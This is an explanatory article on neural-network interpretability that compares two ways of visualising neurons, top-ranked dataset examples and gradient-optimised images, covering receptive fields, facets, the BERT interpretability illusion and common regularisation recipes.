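# Visualising neurons with optimised images and dataset examples: diversity and recurring patterns

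## What does it mean to visualise a neuron?

An image-recognition network uses a long series of arithmetic steps to turn the pixel values of a picture into a label such as "bell pepper". Along the way, it produces many thousands of intermediate numbers, each the output of a small calculation called a neuron. The number a neuron outputs for a given picture is its activation. Visualising a neuron means finding or making pictures that give it a high activation, in the hope that a person can work out from them what the neuron detects.

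Neuroscientists first had the idea of visualising a neuron by finding the pictures it responds to. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) opens with the 1950s experiments in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen and recorded cells in its visual cortex. One cell responded strongly to a bar of light if it had the right position and tilt. Neuroscientists call such pictures the cell's preferred stimuli. Preferred stimuli are much easier to find in an artificial network, where the experimenter can read every activation exactly and calculate how it would change if any one pixel got a little brighter.

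### From pixels to activations

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional network, the kind used to develop most visualisation methods, processes these grids with filters, which are small blocks of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The network lays a filter over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it, sums the products and adds a constant. In the first layer, the sum is large when the image is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative, so the filter works as a template. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero. The network moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

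The result is a new grid with one activation for each position of the filter. One filter applied at every position is a channel. But *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) calls the output grid a feature map, and uses "channel" for things like the red, green and blue of a photograph.

CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of notes for a Stanford University course, describes the first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. The input is 227 × 227 pixels. The layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, which move across the image with a stride of 4 pixels. Each filter therefore has (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side, and the layer outputs 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 activations. The 3,025 neurons in each channel share one filter, so the layer has 34,944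 parameters instead of the roughly 105 million it would need if every neuron had its own weights. Because neurons in the same channel differ only in which part of the image they cover, one picture can represent all of them.

A unit is either a single neuron or a whole channel, depending on which someone wants to visualise. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, uses channels for most of its pictures. A channel gives thousands of activations for one image, so anyone ranking images by channel must first reduce those activations to one number, for instance by averaging.

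Later layers repeat the process on the output of earlier ones, and a filter there spans all the channels below it. Between them, many networks place pooling steps, which slide a window over each grid and keep only one number per window, often the largest. Each step widens the part of the original image that can affect a given neuron. This part is the neuron's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers follow one another in a single line:

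$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$. Suppose the first layer has a filter of width 11 and stride 4, the second has a pooling window of width 3 and stride 2, and the third has a filter of width 5. A neuron in the third layer then has a receptive field 1 + 10 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. The field is much wider by the last layers. It reaches 195 pixels in a version of AlexNet and 483 in the 50-layer ResNet, where it is wider than the images such a network usually takes.

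The formula gives the outer limit of the receptive field. Pixels near the centre have more influence than pixels at the edge because they reach the neuron by more routes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the pixels with a real effect fill only a fraction of the theoretical field. For a neuron in an early layer, a small crop is therefore more useful to look at than a whole photograph.

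Vision transformers split an image into patches instead of sliding filters of this kind across it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels wide. With $P = 16$, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches. The network flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), multiplies the list by a trained matrix, and adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. Self-attention layers, which mix information between all the patches at once, then alternate with small two-layer networks, which process each patch separately with the same weights.

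A neuron in one of these small networks is therefore much like a channel, with one activation per patch. The smallest model in the paper has 3,072 such neurons in each of its 12 blocks. Unlike a channel, though, a neuron lacks a local receptive field, because from the first self-attention layer onwards any patch can affect the activation at any other.

### Two questions about one unit

Write $a(x)$ for the activation that an image $x$ produces in some unit. One can then ask which image in a collection $D$, say the 1.3 million training photographs of ImageNet, activates the unit most:

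$$x_{D} = \arg\max_{x \in D} a(x)$$

The expression "arg max" stands for the input at which a function is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. Or one can drop the collection and ask which possible image would activate the unit most:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x:\ \lVert x \rVert = \rho} a(x)$$

The condition under the second arg max fixes the norm of the image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without such a limit, a first-layer unit would have no best image, because its activation is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ plus a constant, and doubling the contrast of a good image doubles that sum. With the limit, the only best image is $x^{*} = \rho\, w / \lVert w \rVert$, the filter itself rescaled. We can therefore read the exact answer to the second question off the weights of a first-layer unit, but we can't do this for deeper units.

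The two searches are very different in size. $D$ is a finite list, so a computer can run every photograph through the network and find the one with the highest activation with certainty. The number of possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, at 256 levels of brightness per colour, has more than 360,000 digits. That is too many to test, so researchers start from one image and change its pixels step by step to raise the activation.

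If the same limits apply to both searches, the true maximum over all images cannot be lower than the maximum over the collection, because every photograph is also a possible image. But the second formula does not require $x^{*}$ to resemble a photograph or any other input the network will receive.

The first search produces dataset examples, and the second produces optimised images. People seldom stop at one picture. Nguyen and colleagues, in the 2019 survey, describe the top nine photographs as the usual display, and an optimisation can be run many times from different starting points. Both methods therefore produce a set of pictures, and we can ask how varied each set is.

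### Facets and diversity

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) studied the "grocery store" output unit in an AlexNet-style network. Rows of fruit and vegetables and shop fronts seen from the car park both activate this unit. Each visually different kind of input that activates a unit is one of its facets.

The diversity of a set of pictures is the number of distinct facets of a unit that it reveals, not how different the pictures look. Nine images of a red pepper, each with the pepper in a new place and on a new background, have little in common pixel by pixel, but they reveal only one facet of a bell-pepper unit. A picture of a shelf of artichokes and one of a shopfront reveal two facets of the grocery-store unit, so that set has a diversity of two. A procedure that forces pictures to differ can make a set look more varied without revealing anything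 more about the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that such pressure sometimes puts unrelated details, such as eyes, into optimised images.

The count also depends on how finely one sorts the pictures, for example on whether a red pepper and a green pepper count as one facet or two. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the training photographs of each class into ten clusters, but they chose that number and note that fewer or more would also work. A diversity of seven therefore means little on its own. The count is useful for comparing two sets of pictures for the same unit, provided both are sorted in the same way.

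Artichokes and shopfronts look nothing alike, but one idea covers both. Some units respond to things that no single idea covers. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to cats, foxes and also car bodies, and researchers now call units like it polysemantic. Both polysemantic units and units with many related facets produce a mixed set of pictures, so the mixture alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Someone has to judge whether a single description fits every picture. This is easy for output units, which have labels. A unit in the middle of the network has none, so someone who finds both human and lion faces among its pictures has to decide whether "face" is what they share.

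### Stripes, frequency and phase

Optimised images often contain stripes, grids or a fine noise, and it takes a few terms from signal processing to describe them exactly. Imagine a grey image, 224 pixels wide, with soft vertical stripes. Along any row, the brightness at column $x$ follows a cosine:

$$b(x) = m + A\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f x}{224} - \varphi\right)$$

The average brightness is $m$. The spatial frequency $f$ is the number of light-dark cycles across the image. At $f = 4$ the stripes are broad, with each cycle spanning 56 pixels, while at $f = 56$ each cycle spans 4. The finest possible stripes have $f = 112$, where light and dark columns alternate. The magnitude $A$ is the contrast of the stripes, and when it is zero the image is plain grey. The phase $\varphi$ sets the position of the stripes without changing their width or contrast. At $f = 4$, changing the phase by a quarter-cycle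 shifts the stripes by 14 pixels, and changing it by a half-cycle swaps the light and dark bands.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns like this one, at many frequencies and angles, plus a constant. Each pattern is a Fourier component with its own magnitude and phase. A colour image needs one such sum for each of its three grids. Vertical and horizontal stripes added together make a soft grid. The finest checkerboard, in which every pixel differs from its four neighbours, is a single diagonal component. Stripes with hard edges combine the basic cosine with weaker ones at three, five, seven times its frequency and so on, so a sharp edge always includes high frequencies.

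The magnitudes measure how much of each stripe width an image contains, and the phases determine where the light bands of different components line up, and therefore where the outlines fall. Keeping a photograph's magnitudes but scrambling its phases leaves a cloudy texture with no recognisable object.

### The first pictures

Both questions appear on the same page of *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a 2009 technical report from the Université de Montréal by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues. They first considered collecting the inputs that activate a unit most, but saw two difficulties, deciding how many to keep and working out what those inputs had in common. They then pointed out that they didn't have to search only among existing samples. They framed the problem as finding, among all inputs of a fixed norm, the one that maximises the unit's activation, and named the technique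 activation maximisation.

Their networks were small, some trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and others on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural scenes. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes like malformed numerals, and some second-layer units in the natural-scene networks produced gratings, or regular stripes. For a given unit, most random starting points led to roughly the same picture. This surprised the researchers, and it no longer held when they used 20 × 20 pixel patches. They suspected that the method had worked so well because the data were so simple.

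*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) credits Erhan and colleagues with the method and names a Google and Stanford team as the next to use it. That team's paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012, first circulated in 2011), also cites a 2005 paper by Berkes and Wiskott for the idea, so the idea is a little older than Erhan and colleagues' Montréal report.

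Le and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, without labels, for three days on 1,000 machines. Its filters covered small regions but did not share weights across positions, so its units were single neurons, not channels. They then tested every neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time.

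For this neuron, the team printed the 48 test images with the highest activations and, underneath, one optimised image. Both showed faces. The photographs are weaker evidence that the neuron responds to faces, because the team had picked it for its score on the same test set, and over a third of that set was faces. The team calculated the optimised image without using any photographs, so the face in it is stronger evidence. The team said it used both methods because the top test images may partly reflect noise, while an optimisation can get stuck at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists.

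## What do dataset examples show, and what do they hide?

To find dataset examples, a researcher runs every image in a collection through the network, sorts the images by how strongly they activate one unit, and displays the top ones. Nguyen and colleagues count the need to test each neuron on a large set of images as a drawback, but this takes less work than it sounds because a single pass through the collection gives the activations of every unit. A common choice is the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs kept out of the training data.

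Much recent work on vision transformers applies the same procedure to features instead of neurons. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is one feature, and it has an activation in every image patch, so researchers can rank images by that activation.

### One number per image

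The way a researcher reduces a channel's activations to one number can change which images rank highest. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compares four ways of doing this in a network with directions trained to match concepts such as "bed". In the second layer, the top ten images for "bed" share warm colours when ranked by mean activation, and boundaries between colours when ranked by maximum activation. According to the paper, this is because the mean depends on the whole image, while the maximum depends on one place in it.

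Suppose a transformer neuron has an activation of 10 in one patch of an image and zero in the other 195, so its mean activation for that image is about 0.05. Another image with an activation of 0.1 in every patch has a mean of 0.1 and ranks higher, although its strongest patch is a hundred times weaker. The mean therefore suits units that respond to textures and scenes, but it can give a low rank to images that produce a small, intense response. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses the mean over patches to rank 50,000 images for each neuron, then shows the top 20 to a vision-language model, along with heatmaps that are bright where the neuron's activation is high.

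### Crops and patches

The next step is to show which part of each photograph caused the response. In an early convolutional layer, researchers crop the image to the receptive field of the neuron with the highest activation. In late layers that field is too wide to help, so they need another method. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, took the nine top images for a feature, calculated a heatmap of the areas responsible for the activation in each, and cut out a square 96 pixels wide around the heatmap's peak. They used these crops to score people's descriptions of the feature.

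In vision transformers, even features in early layers can need much smaller crops. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. Features in early layers often activated in only a few patches, sometimes just one. When patches are 16 pixels wide, one patch covers 1/196 of a photograph, so a viewer who sees only the whole photograph has to guess which patch matters. The researchers found that whole top images explained little about these features, so they also displayed the top patches.

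One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners. It activates when a corner fits the patch grid, but not when the same corner falls across several patches. Corners appear in photographs of almost anything, so a page of whole photographs would probably look like a random selection. It would also hide the effect of the grid.

Patches alone are less helpful deeper in the network. One feature in a later layer responds to the foreheads of various animals, and a forehead is hard to recognise without the rest of the head. Through self-attention, something elsewhere in the image may also cause a patch's activation. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses both whole images and patches. It selects the images in which a feature is most active, finds the patches within them where the activation is strongest, and discards features that are active in too few images. These results all concern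 sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder allows only a few features to be active in each patch, so raw neurons may be less local.

### Why the pictures vary

A ranking scores each photograph independently, so if two facets activate a unit about equally, photographs of both will reach the top of the list without an extra step. The photographs also differ in background, lighting and viewpoint because people took them at different times and places. Optimisation, by contrast, usually produces one image that activates the unit very strongly.

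Real photographs can also include things a researcher would not have thought to test. *Feature Visualization* shows dataset examples for a channel that responds mostly to the texture of dog fur. One shows a spoon whose texture and colour are close enough to fur to activate the channel, which is good evidence against the simpler guess that the channel detects dogs.

The article also points out that a dataset contains images at every level of activation, while optimisation produces an extreme positive example and perhaps an extreme negative one. People who show only the top nine dataset images lose most of this advantage.

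### What lies below the top of the list

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit has two facets, A and B. A collection contains 1,000 images of facet A, with activations spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.0, and 1,000 images of facet B, with activations spread evenly from 0.7 to 0.9. About 500 images have an activation above 0.9, and all of them show A. The top nine images therefore show only A, and so do the top 500, a quarter of the collection. Of the top 600, only about 50 show B.

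Yet B also activates the neuron strongly, averaging 0.8 compared with 0.9 for A. This small difference is enough to keep B out of the examples shown, because they are ranked by activation and only the top ones appear.

Sampling from bands of activation solves the problem in this example. The band between 0.8 and 0.9 contains 500 images of each facet, so nine images drawn from it at random would all show A only about once in 512 tries. Between 0.7 and 0.8, every image shows B.

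Something similar happens in real networks. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, plotted which classes activate two channels in the last group of layers of a ResNet-50. For channel 136, high activations came from snow and skiing, and lower ones from dog-like animals. Channel 140 responded to different kinds of bird at different activation levels. A page of top images would have missed channel 136's response to dog-like animals and made channel 140 look more specialised than it is.

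To test whether weak activations matter to the network, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of the ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the accuracy and the loss (the error score that training reduces) changed for each of the 50,000 validation images. They added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most. The table gives the averages over all channels.

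| Top images included | Share of the collection | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

The last two columns would match if every image counted equally. Each of the top 15 images counts for almost nine times as much as an average image, which is a good reason to look at them first, but together they account for about 0.25% of what the channel does. In the first layer, the top 15 images each count for less than twice as much as an average image.

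Images that activate a unit less strongly are harder to interpret. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a program that describes units in words, shows random samples from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the most interpretable units in two networks. The descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours and other simple properties fitted these wider samples better than descriptions of objects did.

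This drift could mean that the units have other facets, but the collection may also have run out of suitable images. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs of each class, or 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector of one class would have images of other things ranked below its top 50. *CLIP-Dissect* suggests that the shortage of images for each object explains part of the result. Printing the activation beside each picture helps, because an unrelated image at 80% of the maximum is much stronger evidence of another facet than one at 5%.

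Researchers can also group the images before choosing which to show. *Feature Visualization* describes work by Wei and colleagues, who recorded activations over an entire training set and clustered them to separate the facets of a class. Showing a few images from each cluster can reveal a facet that makes up only a small part of the list. The result still depends on where the researcher cuts off the list. In the illustration above, the top 1,000 images include about 250 of facet B, but the top 500 include none.

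Researchers sometimes add the least activating images, which show what the unit does not respond to. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, measured how much this helps. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, examples for a sparse-autoencoder feature and asked it which of two new images activated the feature more. Adding images with low activations to the top images raised its accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset and network. The gains were largest for bird photographs, where the top images look much alike.

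Part of such a gain can come from elimination. In an experiment by Colin and colleagues, people saw the least activating images for units of a ResNet-50, with uninformative images in place of the most activating ones. They still chose correctly between two new images 60.0% of the time, against 50% by chance. If a unit cannot output negative numbers, thousands of images may tie for the lowest activation, zero, and the choice among them is then arbitrary.

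### Causes and their companions

A high activation shows that something in the photograph activates the unit, but not what. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a unit that activates for a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Looking at more photographs doesn't resolve this if most birds in the collection are sitting on branches. If the unit responds to birds, the branch is then a confounder, because it appears with birds so often that photographs with branches also rank high.

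Cropping can separate a bird from a branch because they occupy different pixels, but it can't separate properties that occupy the same pixels, such as a feather's colour and texture. Gu and colleagues show two features that activate on nearly the same images and in nearly the same regions, although one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density.

Another of their features activates on birds with pale tail feathers, but the top and bottom images would also fit a feature for the tail's pose, its prominence, or birds in flight. To decide between these explanations, the researchers changed only this feature's activation inside the network and used a decoder to turn the altered patch representations back into an image. Increasing the activation made the tail whiter.

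Changing one thing in an image and observing the activation gives stronger evidence about what causes it than any ranking does. The method is not yet very reliable, though. In tests on features in individual patches, the activation moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Adding the altered images to the top and bottom examples improved the language model's predictions in seven of eight settings, but never by more than 1.8 points.

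### Images that the collection lacks

If a unit detects something that no photograph in the collection shows, the list will still contain nine top images, which are only the closest matches. A reader can't tell from them that another image would activate the unit more strongly. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) both still list missing images as a weakness of dataset search.

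*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tests how much the image collection matters by labelling the same neurons twice, first with photographs from ADE20k and then with photographs from Pascal. It uses Network Dissection, a program that labels a neuron by comparing the image regions where it activates with regions that people have outlined and named. Of 123 neurons, 69 received very different labels. Polysemantic neurons explain little of this, since only seven of the 69 responded strongly to both of their labels. Some of the disagreement may arise because the program can only assign labels that the collection contains.

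The best-known case of this problem comes from language. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences instead of images by how strongly they activated neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They used the 768 numbers that represent a whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each list on its own seemed to show clearly what the neuron detects.

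The researchers then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. They drew sets of ten sentences from four collections. Some sets held the top ten sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons, others held the top ten for one of 33 random directions (weighted sums of all the neurons, with random weights), and 29 sets held random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

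The random directions produced patterns in 82% of cases, slightly more often than the neurons did. A coherent set of top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a single meaning, since in BERT an arbitrary mixture of neurons gives equally coherent sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the collections cover different parts of the language, and a simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten in any direction tend to come from one cluster of related sentences. Third, people are good at finding patterns, and individual annotators reported between 0.56 and 1.6 per set on average. A few unusual Quora sentences appeared in many of the lists, but the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

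"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that for about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four text collections. That is far more than chance would produce, and the paper does not conclude that BERT's neurons are meaningless. It recommends testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

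Later papers on language models discuss the illusion without repeating the experiment. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) treats it as a weakness of relying on dataset samples. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results are less vulnerable to the illusion because it studies neurons that promote one particular next word, and because each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of the Pile, a text collection assembled from many smaller ones. Checking that the prompts come from at least two parts is weaker than ranking each part separately, because nearly all the prompts in a mixed list can still come from one part. The paper accepts that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in a particular kind of text.

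## How does optimisation make an image, and why so often the same one?

Activation maximisation changes an image's pixels a little at a time to raise one unit's activation, while the network's weights stay fixed. The result is a new image, whereas a ranking can only return images already in the dataset.

### The basic loop

A run usually starts from random noise. Erhan and colleagues gave every pixel its own random value between 0 and 1. The computer puts this image through the network to calculate the unit's activation, $a(x)$. It then works backwards through the same arithmetic, from the activation to the pixels, to find the gradient. For each colour value of each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value grew slightly and the others stayed the same. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and one backward pass gives the gradient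 for all of them.

The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats the process:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size. Values with a positive gradient increase, values with a negative gradient decrease, and those with the most influence on the activation change the most. This procedure is called gradient ascent.

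Optimisation is easy to check on a first-layer unit, because the unit's best image is its own filter, $w$. The gradient is also $w$ for every image, so each step adds a little more of the filter. If the computer rescales the image to a fixed norm each time, the noise fades until only the filter is left. In deeper units the gradient depends on the image, so the computer has to recalculate it at every step. For example, once part of a curve has appeared, the next step may extend it.

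Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of their training examples, and stopped when the activation was barely rising. Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 instead gave worse results. They maximised the weighted sum that enters the unit, before its final nonlinear function. This choice matters in networks that replace negative sums with zero. While the sum is negative, small changes to the pixels don't affect the unit's output, so the output's gradient is zero and trying to maximise it would never change the image.

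### Choosing what to maximise

The same loop can maximise any number that the network computes smoothly from the image. This number is called the objective, and *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices. In the table, $a_{ijc}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $s_k$ is the score for class $k$.

| Objective | Formula | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | $a_{ijc}$ | Only pixels in its receptive field change |
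| Whole channel | $\sum_{ij} a_{ijc}$ | The pattern counts at every position, so copies tend to fill the image |
| Whole layer | $\sum_{ijc} a_{ijc}^2$ | Patterns that already activate the layer grow stronger |
| Class score before softmax | $s_k$ | Evidence for the class increases |
| Class probability after softmax | $p_k$ | Evidence for the class increases, or evidence for other classes falls |

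DeepDream, a Google project from 2015, uses the whole-layer objective. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so the most active neurons have the most influence on the next step. If a cloud's slight resemblance to a dog activates neurons that respond to dogs, optimisation makes the cloud look more like a dog.

The last two rows differ because of softmax, the function that turns a classifier's scores, or logits, into probabilities that add up to 1:

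$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three classes each have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of one third. Raising the first logit to 5 gives that class a probability of 0.91. Lowering the other two to −1 gives it the same probability, without adding anything from the first class to the image.

*Feature Visualization* found that optimising a class's logit, its score before softmax, gave better-looking images than optimising its probability. The usual explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability by lowering the other classes' logits instead of raising the target's. The article suggests another possible reason, that softmax is harder to optimise through. But it also reports no improvement from a version of the probability objective that is normally easier to optimise, which counts slightly against this suggestion.

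Logits have the opposite weakness. According to the 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues, maximising the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer softmax for finding what is unique to a unit. The better objective depends on whether the goal is to find what activates a unit or what distinguishes it from similar units.

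In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimised images for a network that predicts brain activity from video. They maximised the predicted activity in one brain region minus the average elsewhere, because maximising the region alone tended to activate many regions at once. Even so, their image for the visual area V3 produced a higher predicted response in the neighbouring area V4 (0.251) than in V3 itself (0.179).

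### Keeping noise out

Maximising an activation without any restriction rarely gives a picture that a person can interpret. The survey shows a result for the "bell pepper" output that the network classifies as a bell pepper, although people see only fine, meaningless patterns. (Strides and pooling are part of the cause.) Researchers therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$, called a regulariser, from the activation:

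$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\bigr)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2}$$

In a row of 224 pixels, one change from black (0) to white (1) adds 1 to the total variation, whether it takes one pixel or fifty. Stripes that alternate at every pixel add 223. Penalising total variation therefore suppresses rapid alternation much more than it suppresses a single sharp edge.

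Blurring the image slightly at each step also suppresses high frequencies, but it preserves edges less well. Suppose each blur keeps 99% of the contrast in broad stripes and 50% in fine ones. After ten steps, the broad stripes have about 90% of their contrast left and the fine stripes about 0.1%, unless the gradient has restored some of it. Sharp edges also contain high frequencies, so they soften along with the noise.

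With random transformations, the computer shifts the image a little (known as jitter), rotates it or changes its size before each step. A pattern can then build up only if it activates the unit in many slightly different positions. Shifting the finest stripes by one pixel swaps every light column with a dark one, so a neuron that matched them perfectly now receives the reverse pattern. The same shift moves stripes with a 56-pixel cycle by only 1/56 of a cycle. But a fine texture can survive jitter if it activates the unit wherever it falls, whereas total variation would still weaken it.

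In their 2016 paper on facets, Nguyen and colleagues compared several of these regularisers by eye. Blurring alone left the images too soft. Total variation alone worked as well as total variation with jitter, and so did blurring when they added jitter and gradually reduced the blur.

None of these regularisers controls the overall layout. An image for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper, because adding another piece raises the activation, as does strengthening an existing one. Nguyen and colleagues reduced this repetition by starting with heavy smoothing, which tended to produce one blurry object, and then sharpening mainly the centre of the image.

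### The 2017 recipe

The settings that many later papers adapt come from *Feature Visualization*, by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. Each run has 2,560 steps. In every step, the computer

1. pads the image by 16 pixels to avoid artefacts at the edges;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random;
4. rotates it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
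5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding;
6. calculates the gradient and updates the image with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.05.

Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, divides each number's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so all the numbers move at similar speeds. Here, a number moves by about 0.05 per step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign and size.

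Adam changes the image's Fourier components, the striped patterns that add up to it, rather than its pixel values. The computer converts the components into pixels whenever it shows the image to the network. Each run stores a separate set of components for each of three colour coordinates, which replace red, green and blue. In photographs, the red, green and blue values at a point tend to rise and fall together, because much of the variation is in brightness. The team measured these correlations in the training set and used them to define new coordinates that are uncorrelated.

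The recipe also scales the components because photographs contain much more contrast at low frequencies than at high ones. Changing the stored number for a broad stripe by 0.05 alters the image much more than the same change for a fine stripe.

### A different path to the same peaks

Write $z$ for the stored numbers and $x = Mz$ for the image they produce, where the matrix $M$ includes both the scaling and the conversion to pixels. A plain gradient step in $z$ changes the image by

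$$\Delta x = \epsilon\, M M^{\top}\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}$$

$M$ appears twice because the computer converts the gradient from pixels to stored numbers, then converts the updated numbers back into pixels. As long as $M$ is invertible, $\Delta x$ is zero only where the ordinary pixel gradient is zero. An image that locally maximises the activation in one set of coordinates therefore also does so in the other, with the same activation.

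Optimisation takes a different route to the peak. If the scaling divides each component by its frequency $f$, then for equal pixel gradients each component grows at a rate proportional to $1/f^2$, so stripes with 4 cycles across the image grow 196 times as fast as stripes with 56. Adam largely cancels one of the two factors of $1/f$, which reduces the ratio to about 14. Without any scaling, plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as in pixels, because the Fourier transform alone only rotates the axes.

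Most units' activations have many peaks, and the path a run takes determines which one it reaches. The starting points that lead to a peak form its basin of attraction. If one peak requires fine noise and another a broad shape, making broad patterns grow faster enlarges the second peak's basin and shrinks the first's. A total variation penalty, by contrast, changes the quantity the run maximises, so it can move or remove a peak.

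This argument applies to runs that reach a peak, but many stop earlier. *Feature Visualization* reports that results kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially. It leaves open whether Fourier coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. Images optimised in Fourier coordinates still had fewer high-frequency patterns when every other regulariser was switched off.

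Some versions do restrict the possible images. Bladon and Bent stored only a 64 × 64 grid of Fourier components for an image 256 pixels wide. This excludes stripes with more than 32 cycles across the image, so a run cannot reach any peak whose image contains them.

### The recipe since 2025

Recent papers still use the 2017 recipe or parts of it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* stores the image as Fourier components, applies random shifts, scaling and rotation, and runs for 1,000 steps. The paper applies this method to logits and hidden channels in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The transformer's logits gave more diffuse images without clear outlines.

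Other researchers keep the random transformations but optimise pixels directly. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes runs of 2,000 steps from noise on ResNet50, VGG16 and Inception-V3, with jitter and total variation. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applied a similar method to sparse-autoencoder features. He used 16 pixels of padding, 8 pixels of jitter, random scaling and rotation, and penalties on total variation and large pixel values. For a feature associated with golf balls, circular shapes appeared in the noise first, then the ball's texture.

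*VITAL* (2025) compares its own method with Fourier optimisation as a baseline, using three random starts for each ImageNet class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) is more critical of Fourier optimisation, reporting that high frequencies eventually spoil the images from newer networks. Like several other papers, it addresses this by tying the image more closely to real photographs.

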